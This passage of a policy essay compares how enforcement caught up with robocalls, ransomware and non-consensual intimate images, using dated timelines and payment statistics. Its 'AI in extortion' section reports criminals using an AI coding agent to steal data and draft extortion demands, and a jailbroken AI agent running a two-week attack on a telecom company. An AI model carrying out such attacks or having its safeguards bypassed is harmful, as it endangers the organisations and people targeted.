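A robocaller can change names or operate from abroad, but every call must enter the American network through some phone company. In its 2022 report, the FCC called gateway providers, the first American companies to receive a call from abroad, a "critical choke-point". A chokepoint is a party that most misuse must pass through. The FCC built its newer system around phone companies, using three tools.

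The first is caller-ID authentication, known as STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and one of three ratings. It gives the top rating if it knows the customer and has checked the customer's right to use the number. It gives the middle rating if it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and the lowest if it can verify neither, as with many calls from abroad. The company receiving the call checks the signature and uses the rating to decide whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

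The system has large gaps. It works only on networks that use internet technology, and many small carriers still run older equipment. Only about 45 percent of call traffic carries the top rating, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rating also isn't based on what the caller intends to say, so a scammer who rents a genuine number can legitimately get the top one.

Traceback identifies the company that let a call into the phone network. Each company along the route knows only which company handed it the call, so investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each one. Now the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, starts with the recipient's carrier and asks each company in turn where it got the call. Since January 2024, every company has had to answer within 24 hours. The group began 3,606 tracebacks in 2024, roughly one for every 15 million robocalls,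 though a single traceback can expose a whole campaign.

The third tool, the Robocall Mitigation Database, lets the FCC punish companies without collecting any money. Since 2021, phone companies have had to file a plan there for preventing illegal calls. Other companies must refuse calls from unlisted companies, so removing a company effectively disconnects it. A removed company needs the approval of two FCC bureaus to return, according to NTD's *FCC Disconnects 1,200 Voice Service Providers in Robocall Crackdown*.

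In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 companies to fix their filings or explain why it should not remove them. In early August 2025 it removed 185 companies, all of which had appeared in tracebacks, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Nearly all of the roughly 1,400 removals since January 2025 happened that month, and many were for defective paperwork rather than proven illegal calls. It is too early to be confident that this is sustained enforcement.

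The FCC has continued to act on a smaller scale. In November 2026 it cut off eight companies for ignoring tracebacks, and other carriers had two days to stop taking their calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026).

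Eric Priezkalns, a former telecom risk manager, thinks this whole approach is a mistake. In Commsrisk's *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress*, he argues that the government imposes costs on honest phone companies because it can't punish criminals, who then have every reason to keep trying. His criticism of the fines is fair. But some small carriers make their money from bulk calls, and disconnecting them takes that business away. The more serious problem may be that new carriers can replace them, since they are so cheap to set up. A Senate bill would require each company to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, which would make it more expensive to start again under another name.

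The largest phone companies had reasons to cooperate, although the political economy explanation predicts that phone companies would resist paying for these measures. Very short calls take up their network capacity and earn them little. Their trade association had set up the traceback group in 2015, four years before Congress required one. Most of the companies at risk of disconnection are probably small.

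Rules that would have restricted lawful marketers have done worse. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down an FCC requirement that people consent separately to calls from each seller, three days before it was due to take effect. The court ruled that the FCC had exceeded its authority, so the decision isn't direct evidence of lobbying. The FCC has also postponed until 2027 a rule under which one opt-out would stop all of a company's automated calls and texts.

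### Calls and complaints since the crackdown

The number of calls did fall, but the timing makes it hard to credit the removals. Monthly volume peaked at about 5 billion in April 2025 and was already falling when the FCC acted in August. It reached just under 3.8 billion in October, as YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports, but had risen to 4.25 billion by June 2026. Volume in 2026 was still running about 13 percent below the year before, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). The removals may have helped keep it down, but something else must have started the decline.

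Complaints fell much further and much earlier. Those in the FCC's main robocall category, which also covers junk faxes, dropped from 100,104 in 2018 to 38,657 in 2020, before authentication became mandatory, and stood at 33,137 in 2024. The FTC received about 5 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal 2021 and 2.6 million in fiscal 2025, although the 2025 figure was up from 2024. The FTC partly credits its lawsuits against internet phone companies. People may also complain less because their phones now label or silence suspicious calls, or because they have given up.

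Some of the misuse has probably moved to text messages, which caller-ID authentication does not cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to Robokiller, another blocking app. In 2025 Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to scammers posing as someone else, who most often made contact by automated text.

### The New Hampshire call

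Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid someone $150 to make the recording, and he was later fined $6 million over the calls.

On February 2, twelve days after the calls, the FCC adopted its ruling that the 1991 act covers AI-generated voices. On February 6 it sent a formal warning to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put the calls on the network and given them the top authentication rating. The FCC proposed Kramer's fine in May and confirmed it in September. By comparison, Rising Eagle's fine came almost two years after its billion calls.

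Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government* points out that the FCC fined Kramer for spoofing, which had been illegal since 2010. The fine therefore did not depend on the ruling on AI voices.

Enforcement started quickly but led to little punishment. Kramer did not pay, and in December 2024 the FCC referred the fine to the Justice Department. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

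Publicity may explain only part of the FCC's speed. The calls imitated a sitting president during an election, but the Rhodes case was also political and notorious, and the FCC took more than two years to issue an order in it. The other forfeiture orders do suggest that publicity affects which cases the FCC chooses. Three of the six concerned political messages, and Rhodes, Burkman and Wohl together made only 6,100 of the calls at issue.

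Several practical conditions were also better in 2024. The 24-hour traceback rule had taken effect less than two weeks before the calls. The FCC had opened its inquiry into AI voices in 2023, and it could apply an existing statute without waiting for Congress. Both Kramer and Lingo were within reach of American law. The ruling also placed little new burden on organised businesses, because it extended consent rules they already had to follow to a new kind of voice. The publicity probably explains why the FCC treated the case as urgent, but the agency could act within weeks only because the law and the means of tracing the calls were already in place.

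## Case history: ransomware

Ransomware was illegal under blackmail laws before anyone had written any. In December 1989 about 20,000 people received a floppy disk in the post that was presented as holding information about AIDS. After the computer restarted about 90 times, a program from the disk scrambled the computer's file names and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Police arrested the biologist Joseph Popp early in 1990, but an English court found him unfit to stand trial.

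| Date | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| First documented misuse | December 1989, the "AIDS Trojan" |
| First law that plainly forbids it | Already in force in 1989: laws against blackmail and extortion, and a U.S. computer-crime law of 1986 |
| First enforcement action | 1990, the arrest of Joseph Popp |
| Mass stage | Some time after CryptoLocker (2013), and clearly by 2020 |
| Sustained enforcement | From 2021 |
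| First measured fall in misuse | Payments and reported incidents fell in 2022, but both reached a record in 2023; payments fell again in 2024 and 2025 |

The enforcement lag is more than thirty years if counted from 1989, but for most of that time there was little to enforce against. Popp's program contained the key needed to undo its own damage, so experts could repair the disks. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described a version that avoided this weakness by using public-key cryptography, in which one key locks data and a different one unlocks it. If the program contains only the locking key, the victim can't find the unlocking key by taking the program apart and has to get it from the extortionist. The forecast was accurate, and governments did little with it, which fits the salience explanation. But in 1996 it was also hard to see how an extortionist could collect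 the money safely.

### How extortion became cheap

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined this kind of encryption with payment in bitcoin. Bitcoin is a cryptocurrency, so payments don't pass through a bank that could stop them or identify the recipient. The U.S. Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) found that 97 percent of the reported ransomware payments were in bitcoin.

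Criminals then no longer needed technical skill, because they could rent ransomware. Developers write the program and let other criminals, called affiliates, use it for a share of each ransom. Other specialists sell access to networks they have broken into, or launder the proceeds. Lawfare's *It's Time to Surge Resources Into Prosecuting Ransomware Gangs*, written by a former federal prosecutor shortly after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, attributes the sharp rise in attacks to this division of labour. The security firm Group-IB found that affiliates using rented programs carried out two-thirds of the attacks it analysed in 2020.

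Entry is now very cheap. Sellers offered access to a victim's network for an average of about $671 in 2025, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a median ransom of $59,556 that year, using data from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. LockBit, one of the largest groups, took 20 percent of each ransom its affiliates collected. On those figures, an affiliate could buy access about 70 times for every ransom received and break even, ignoring other costs.

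### Safe havens and silent victims

Prosecutors had the laws they needed. British police pursued ransomware offenders under general laws, although Britain had passed no measure specifically against ransomware by 2025, when the Home Office consulted on what would be the first. But the offenders were hard to reach, because most of the groups that attack Britain are in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States or Britain.

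Russian protection has sometimes been explicit. Latvian police seized the devices of two men who ran Scan4you, a service that criminals used to check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. Messages on the devices showed that the men had agreed to give information to the FSB, Russia's security service. In return, the FSB promised not to help an FBI investigation of Scan4you, Lawfare reports.

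Offenders are fairly safe while they stay in their home country, but many travel. In April 2014 a member of Direct Connection, an exclusive Russian-language crime forum, warned about arrests abroad and listed countries that extradite. Eighteen months later the forum's founder, Aleksei Burkov, went on holiday to Israel, where police arrested him. He was eventually extradited to the United States and sentenced to nine years in prison. The same thing happened to an associate who went on holiday to Israel the year after Burkov's arrest.

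According to a Lawfare article, such arrests can take hundreds of subpoenas, dozens of search warrants and requests to several countries, and there are several secret indictments for each successful arrest. The article argues for a "troop surge" of prosecutors and notes that cybercrime was missing from the priorities Attorney General Merrick Garland presented to Congress in May 2021. This is good evidence for the agency capacity explanation. More prosecutors would help with the investigations but could not make Russia hand anyone over.

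Victims made the problem worse by keeping quiet. The FBI had an unusual chance to measure this when it spent seven months secretly inside the systems of a group called Hive and could see whom Hive had attacked. It announced in January 2023 that only about 20 percent of those victims had contacted law enforcement. Companies keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, regulators and the loss of customers, and some pay for secrecy. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes a 2026 leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats that revealed several victims that had paid to keep their incidents private (*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026).

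Ransomware is a difficult case for the political economy explanation, which predicts quick enforcement when the victims are rich and organised. Many victims were large companies, yet they waited years for enforcement. However, the early victims were mostly individuals and small organisations that each lost a few hundred dollars, and the large companies attacked later often had more to gain from keeping quiet than from lobbying for a crackdown.

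### Was Colonial Pipeline the turning point?

On May 7, 2021, the ransomware group DarkSide locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for six days, and drivers emptied petrol stations. The order of events only partly supports the many accounts that say governments began to take ransomware seriously after this attack.

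| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Police in several countries disable Emotet, a network of 1.6 million infected computers that ransomware groups had used |
| April 2021 | The Justice Department creates a Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force |
| Late April 2021 | The independent Ransomware Task Force publishes 48 recommendations |
| May 7, 2021 | DarkSide attacks Colonial Pipeline |
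| May and July 2021 | The Transportation Security Administration orders pipeline companies to report attacks within 12 hours, and then to adopt specific defences |
| June 7, 2021 | The Justice Department recovers about $2.3 million of Colonial's ransom |
| September and November 2021 | The Treasury sanctions Suex and Chatex, two cryptocurrency exchanges that handled ransoms |
| October 2021 | The White House brings 30 governments together in the Counter Ransomware Initiative |
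| March 15, 2022 | The president signs a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks |

Enforcement had begun to pick up before the attack. In *DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack*, Lisa Monaco credited the new Justice Department task force with recovering the ransom and called the recovery the group's first operation of that kind. Investigators followed the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI had the private key. They recovered 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid, though bitcoin's price had fallen since the payment. The other task force, which industry and government experts had formed, had already recommended that governments treat ransomware as a national security matter. Its report came out a week before the attack, according to Rapid7, a security company.

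Harm was also rising quickly, so enforcement might have grown even without the Colonial Pipeline attack. Reported U.S. ransomware payments quadrupled to $416 million in 2020 and reached $590 million in the first half of 2021.

The attack did speed up some government action. Security measures for pipelines had been voluntary, but the federal government issued its first mandatory order within three weeks. Mike Hamilton, a former head of information security for Seattle, told Axios in *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* that it had previously been hard to get the federal government to prioritise such requirements. Other experts described policies that had been "languishing". Ransomware had already disrupted hospitals, schools and local governments without prompting this response. Attacks on the meat company JBS and the software supplier Kaseya within two months kept pressure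 on the government to act.

A vivid attack does not reliably lead to enforcement, however. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States blamed North Korea and charged one programmer, but no sustained campaign against ransomware followed. One likely difference is that WannaCry did relatively little damage in the United States. Another is that officials already had a task force and a list of proposals when Colonial was attacked in 2021. The Colonial attack seems to have been a focusing event that sped up and widened a campaign already under way.

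The reporting law shows how quickly urgency can fade. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to Colonial and to SolarWinds, an earlier espionage campaign. Critical infrastructure companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The organised resistance that political economy predicts came in this case from potential victims, and many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope and less burden.

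### Payments and attacks by year

Chainalysis and FinCEN produce the most useful yearly figures. Chainalysis gathers bitcoin addresses from ransom notes, criminal forums and firms that help victims, and adds up the payments they received worldwide. FinCEN's figures come from American financial firms. The Chainalysis totals below come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

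| Year | Payments worldwide (Chainalysis) | Payments reported in the U.S. (FinCEN) | Incidents reported in the U.S. (FinCEN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | More than in 2024 | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million | No figure yet | No figure yet |

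Both payment series fall in 2022, rise to a record in 2023 and then fall again, so that pattern is fairly reliable, but the exact amounts are less so. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) explains that tracing firms count only payments they can prove with near certainty, so their totals miss a good deal. The totals also grow as investigators identify more addresses. Chainalysis raised its total for 2022 by 24 percent, and its total for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million. A revision as large as the one for 2024 would turn the apparent fall in 2025 into no change. TRM Labs, a rival tracing firm, estimated ransoms for 2025 at about $850 million and described them as fairly steady (Crowdfund Insider, *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated*, 2026).

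FinCEN's data have other problems. They include attempted payments, leave out almost all victims who refused to pay, and have inconsistent totals. The yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to about $2.45 billion, but the report gives the three-year total as "more than $2.1 billion". It also gives two totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion.

Attack counts are a worse measure. Most come from the websites where groups name their victims and threaten to publish stolen data. Claimed attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports the security firm Bitdefender's count of 4,641 for the first half of 2026, up from 4,381 a year earlier. Criminals may exaggerate, and they mainly list victims who haven't paid, so the count can rise without any more attacks if fewer victims pay. A group that attacks 100 companies may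 list 40 of them if 60 pay, but 80 if only 20 pay.

A smaller share of victims seems to be paying. Chainalysis put the share at 78.9 percent in 2022 and 28.8 percent in 2025. Coveware found that nearly 80 percent of the incidents it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment, although its clients are organisations that hired expert help. The median payment by its clients that quarter was $400,000, far above Chainalysis' median for 2025, probably because those clients are larger than the typical victim.

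Ransoms are only part of the cost. The casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom in 2023 and estimated the damage at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

### What takedowns achieve

In a takedown, police seize or disable a group's servers, often without arresting anyone. The FBI's operation against Hive was unusually helpful to victims. While inside the group's systems, the FBI gave unlocking keys to more than 300 organisations under attack. It estimated that this saved them and earlier victims $130 million in ransoms.

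The two largest takedown targets were BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. Together they accounted for about $648 million of the payments reported to FinCEN from 2022 to 2024, more than a quarter of the total. FinCEN notes that reported payments fell after these operations, from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, though incidents fell by only 2 percent. The takedowns probably explain part of the drop in payments, but there is no comparison group, and victims were already growing less willing to pay.

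The LockBit takedown suggests how such operations could directly discourage victims from paying. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, found that the group's servers still held data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. In May 2024 the agency named the group's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who remains out of reach. Ransomware groups need victims to trust them to keep their promises, and this kind of publicity damages that trust.

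Groups recover, though, and sometimes become more dangerous. LockBit had a new website within a week. BlackCat told its affiliates they could now attack hospitals, and in February 2024 one of them hit Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. Change Healthcare's parent company paid a $22 million ransom. Emotet came back about ten months after police disabled it. By the third quarter of 2026, no group had more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases, so police have no obvious next target.

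Governments have had less success against the safe havens. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, the group behind the Kaseya attack, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and cooperation went no further.

### Banning ransom payments

A victim usually gains by paying if that restores its systems sooner, but each payment makes the next attack more attractive. A ban on payments is meant to solve this problem by removing the choice. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced on December 3 that Britain would forbid payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The government calls the ban the first of its kind, although North Carolina and Florida already bar their public agencies from paying. Medium and large organisations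 would also have to report attacks within 72 hours. Both measures still need an act of Parliament.

The UK's plan is weaker than earlier versions. Martin (2026) writes in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that officials had wanted every victim to report. Victims outside the ban would also have had to notify the government before paying, so that it could block payments to sanctioned groups. Now they will only have to disclose a payment after making it.

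Critics doubt that the ban will deter anyone, because most attackers attack whomever they can. The government won't publish its list of critical infrastructure operators, so an attacker may not know that a victim is barred from paying. In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, negotiators from the security firm Sygnia say that some groups may respond with more aggressive threats. A ban would work best if criminals believed that the government would keep to it even while a hospital's systems were down, but no government of Britain's size has yet had to show that it would.

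### AI in extortion

The best-documented cases come from AI companies that found criminals using their models. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal also used the model to help decide which data to take, how much to demand and how to word the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The same report described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without AI. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the harm had begun.

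Also in August 2025, the security firm ESET described what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, but it was a prototype by researchers at New York University. By November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine was reporting that a jailbroken AI agent (one whose safeguards had been bypassed) had run a two-week attack on a European telecom company. Nobody knows how much AI has contributed to the rise in claimed attacks, because lists of victims don't record the tools used.

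AI could make takedowns less effective. Takedowns work because many affiliates depend on a few developers, and a criminal who can use AI to write the software alone has no supplier for police to disable. Independent attackers already accounted for 6 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, level with the largest group, although fear of takedowns could explain that share as well as AI could. Independent attackers would still have to turn bitcoin into ordinary money. In 2020, five exchanges received 82 percent of all ransomware funds, so exchanges may remain a chokepoint even if the groups break up.

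## Case history: intimate images shared or made without consent

Intimate-image abuse takes less organisation than ransomware because the offender usually has no ransom to collect. The older of its two linked forms is sharing real sexual pictures of someone without that person's consent. This is often called "revenge porn", although many offenders have other motives. The newer form is using software to make a sexual picture of someone who never posed for it.

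| Date | Real images (U.S.) | Synthetic images (U.S.) |
|---|---|---|
| First documented misuse | 1980 at the latest | Late 2017 for AI face-swaps; fakes edited by hand are older |
| First law that plainly forbids it | New Jersey, 2004; federal crime from May 2025 | Virginia, 2019, for adults; federal crime from May 2025 |
| First enforcement action | Early 1980s, a private lawsuit | Uncertain, but by 2023 under child-pornography law |
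| Mass stage | About 2010 | Between 2019 and 2023 |
| Sustained enforcement | Uneven, from about 2014 | 2026 at the earliest |
| First measured fall in misuse | None known | None known |

The 1980 case involved *Hustler* magazine, which printed snapshots sent in by readers. A neighbour stole a nude photograph of a Texas woman, LaJuan Wood, and submitted it with a forged consent form. Wood sued and won damages.

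Thirty years later, people could publish intimate pictures online instead of in a magazine. Hunter Moore opened the website Is Anyone Up? in 2010 and published nude pictures that visitors sent in, often beside the name and social media profile of the person pictured. Kevin Bollaert's site UGotPosted carried more than 10,000 pictures, and he ran a second site that charged people up to $350 to have theirs removed. Both men went to prison, but for other crimes rather than for publishing the pictures as such. Moore had paid someone to break into email accounts and pleaded guilty to hacking and identity theft, and a California jury convicted Bollaert of identity theft and extortion.

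Only a few states had a law against sharing intimate images without consent when California passed one in October 2013. California's law did not at first cover pictures that victims had taken of themselves, but the legislature closed that gap the next year. More than 40 states had laws by 2019, and South Carolina became the last of the 50 to pass one in May 2025.

### What held up action

The victims were nearly as scattered as people who get robocalls, and they had an extra reason to stay quiet, because a lawsuit could put a victim's name in a public record and send more people looking for the pictures. Organised pressure came late. Holly Jacobs, whose own pictures had spread online, founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative in 2012, and the law professor Mary Anne Franks drafted a model statute for the group.

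Authorities and companies responded faster when the victims were famous. When hackers published private pictures of Jennifer Lawrence and other actresses in August 2014, the FBI began investigating almost at once, and prosecutors eventually won convictions against several men for the hacking. Within ten months, Reddit, Twitter and Google had adopted rules against intimate pictures shared without consent. This fits the political economy explanation, since film stars have lawyers, but it also fits the salience explanation.

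Websites faced little legal risk because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of what somebody else posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after a victim has told the service about the harm. Women whose pictures appeared on the site Texxxan sued GoDaddy, which hosted it, and a Texas appeals court dismissed their claims in 2014 because of Section 230.

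One exception to the immunity is intellectual property, so a victim who had taken the picture herself could demand its removal as the copyright owner. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered by posting 50 AI-generated nude pictures on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. The sample was small and covered only one platform.

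Section 230 explains why websites did little, but it does not explain why prosecutors also did little. It has never protected the person who posts a picture, and it does not block federal criminal charges against anyone. Prosecutors had no law that fitted the act, and any new law had to satisfy the First Amendment. The American Civil Liberties Union and a group of booksellers sued over Arizona's 2014 law, which could have covered a newspaper's publication of a newsworthy nude photograph. The state agreed not to enforce the law and later narrowed it. The main dispute was whether prosecutors should have to prove that the offender meant to cause harm. Civil libertarians wanted that requirement as a safeguard. Victims' advocates replied that many offenders post pictures for money or to impress friends, and that the victim loses just as much privacy. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois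 upheld their states' laws in 2019, largely on privacy grounds.

### The falling cost of a fake

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of actresses. The table gives rough figures for what making one fake required at each stage.

| Stage | Skill and materials | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap code, late 2017 | Some programming, hundreds of pictures of the victim, a powerful graphics card | Hours to days | Free software, but hundreds of dollars for the card |
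| FakeApp, January 2018 | The same pictures and card, no programming | Hours to days | The same |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | One photograph and a computer | About 30 seconds | Free with a watermark, $50 without |
| Telegram bot, 2020 | One photograph and a phone | Minutes | Free with a watermark, about $1.50 without |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | A typed request under somebody's photograph | Seconds | Free at first |

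The steepest drop came in the eighteen months between FakeApp and DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first news stories, but copies and similar "nudify" tools spread. By July 2020, users of a single Telegram bot had publicly shared fakes of more than 100,000 women, according to the security firm Sensity. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites and counted 200 million visits to them in six months.

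Children were soon using these tools on each other. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys they knew had made fake nude images of them. Similar cases followed within weeks in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas. At a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two boys made about 350 pictures of some 60 girls. The school received a tip in November 2023 but did not call the police, and the boys continued for months.

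Fakes of the singer Taylor Swift reached far more people. In January 2024 one post on X drew about 47 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. Within a week senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such fakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that July, but the session ended without a House vote, so even a vivid event and a famous victim were not enough to produce a federal law.

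### How many people it affects

Surveys differ widely, mainly because they recruit people in different ways and ask different questions.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenhart, Ybarra and Price-Feeney (2016) | 3,002 American internet users aged 15 and over | Someone posting, or threatening to post, a nude or nearly nude picture of them without permission | 4 percent |
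| Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) | 3,044 American adults recruited through Facebook | Someone sharing, or threatening to share, a sexually explicit picture of them without consent | 12.8 percent |
| Umbach and colleagues (2024) | More than 16,000 adults in 10 countries | Being a victim of "deepfake pornography" | 2.2 percent |
| Thorn (2025) | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | Someone making a deepfake nude of them | About 6 percent |

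The first two surveys took place within about a year of each other, so growth in the misuse can't explain the threefold difference between their figures. Lenhart and colleagues used a random telephone sample. Their lower figure is probably closer to the truth for the whole population, because the other survey recruited through a link on Facebook, and people who answer such a link may be more active online or more interested in the subject. Thorn, a child-safety organisation that also sells detection software, has a stake in the problem. All four surveys miss victims who don't know a picture exists, which must be common with fakes. Nobody has repeated the same question often enough to show a trend.

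### The ban that came early

Congress acted early in one part of this field. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor, including images made entirely by computer. Computer-made images of this kind were still rare, and hardly anyone could have made a convincing one, but Congress expected that to change.

A trade association for the adult film industry challenged the 1996 law, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down the ban on wholly synthetic images. The Court had earlier allowed governments to ban child pornography because making it requires the abuse of a child. Justice Kennedy wrote that the 1996 law covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production." The law was also so broad that it could have applied to mainstream films in which adult actors play teenagers.

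The government made two main arguments about future harm. It argued that synthetic images would encourage abusers, but the Court found the connection too indirect. It also argued that real and fake images would become impossible to tell apart, so defendants could always claim theirs were fake. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Thomas agreed with the result. He noted that the government could not point to any defendant who had escaped conviction this way, but that better technology might one day justify a new law.

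Evidence of that kind does not exist until the harm has begun, so a legislature that acts early will usually lack it. This obstacle fits none of the three explanations well, because Congress was neither captured nor inattentive and no agency was short of staff. The ruling did leave in force a separate part of the 1996 act, which nobody had challenged. That part covers innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, including the fakes made in schools when they are explicit enough. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower ban that covers synthetic images of child abuse if they are legally obscene.

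### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Adults had no such federal protection until 2022, when Congress let victims sue people who share real intimate pictures. The criminal law began with the case of Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate in Aledo made fake nudes of her and other girls. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the case and introduced a bill in June 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Melania Trump campaigned for it, Meta supported it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025.

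One of the Take It Down Act's two parts made it a federal crime, from May 19, 2025, to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, whether the picture is real or a "digital forgery". For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must show that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that the offender meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult. The act does not criminalize making a fake and keeping it private.

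The second part applies to websites and apps that carry users' content. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove an intimate picture, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can seek $53,088 for each violation (FTC, 2026).

Prosecutors brought cases fairly quickly. James Strahler of Ohio harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated pictures between December 2024 and June 2025. He had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and is believed to be the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports a sentence of 15 years, but most of that must reflect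 his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and making obscene images of children.

Two more men were arrested in May 2026. One had allegedly posted fakes of about 90 women and the other of about 50, and their albums were viewed millions of times in total, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. In June the government seized two web domains that held hundreds of thousands of fakes of famous women, including heads of state and first ladies. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* credits Italian police with the tip. French police arrested a suspect in Nice who, unlike most ransomware gangs, lived in a country that cooperates with U.S. investigators.

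These cases are few for a misuse on this scale, and experts told Michigan Public that such prosecutions are getting harder (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026). Many of the victims were famous women, although Strahler's victims and some of those in the New York case were private individuals.

The FTC has mostly sent letters. In May 2026 it reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline, and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to remove pictures (FTC, 2026). The day after the deadline, it warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. A nudify site might therefore satisfy the act by adding a request form while continuing to produce fakes.

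*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists enforcement up to mid-June and includes no lawsuit or fine by the FTC. The agency does not seem to have sued or fined anyone since. The FTC's later work has included advice to the public, such as *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). Six months is too short to conclude that the removal duty will go unenforced.

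### Will platforms remove too much?

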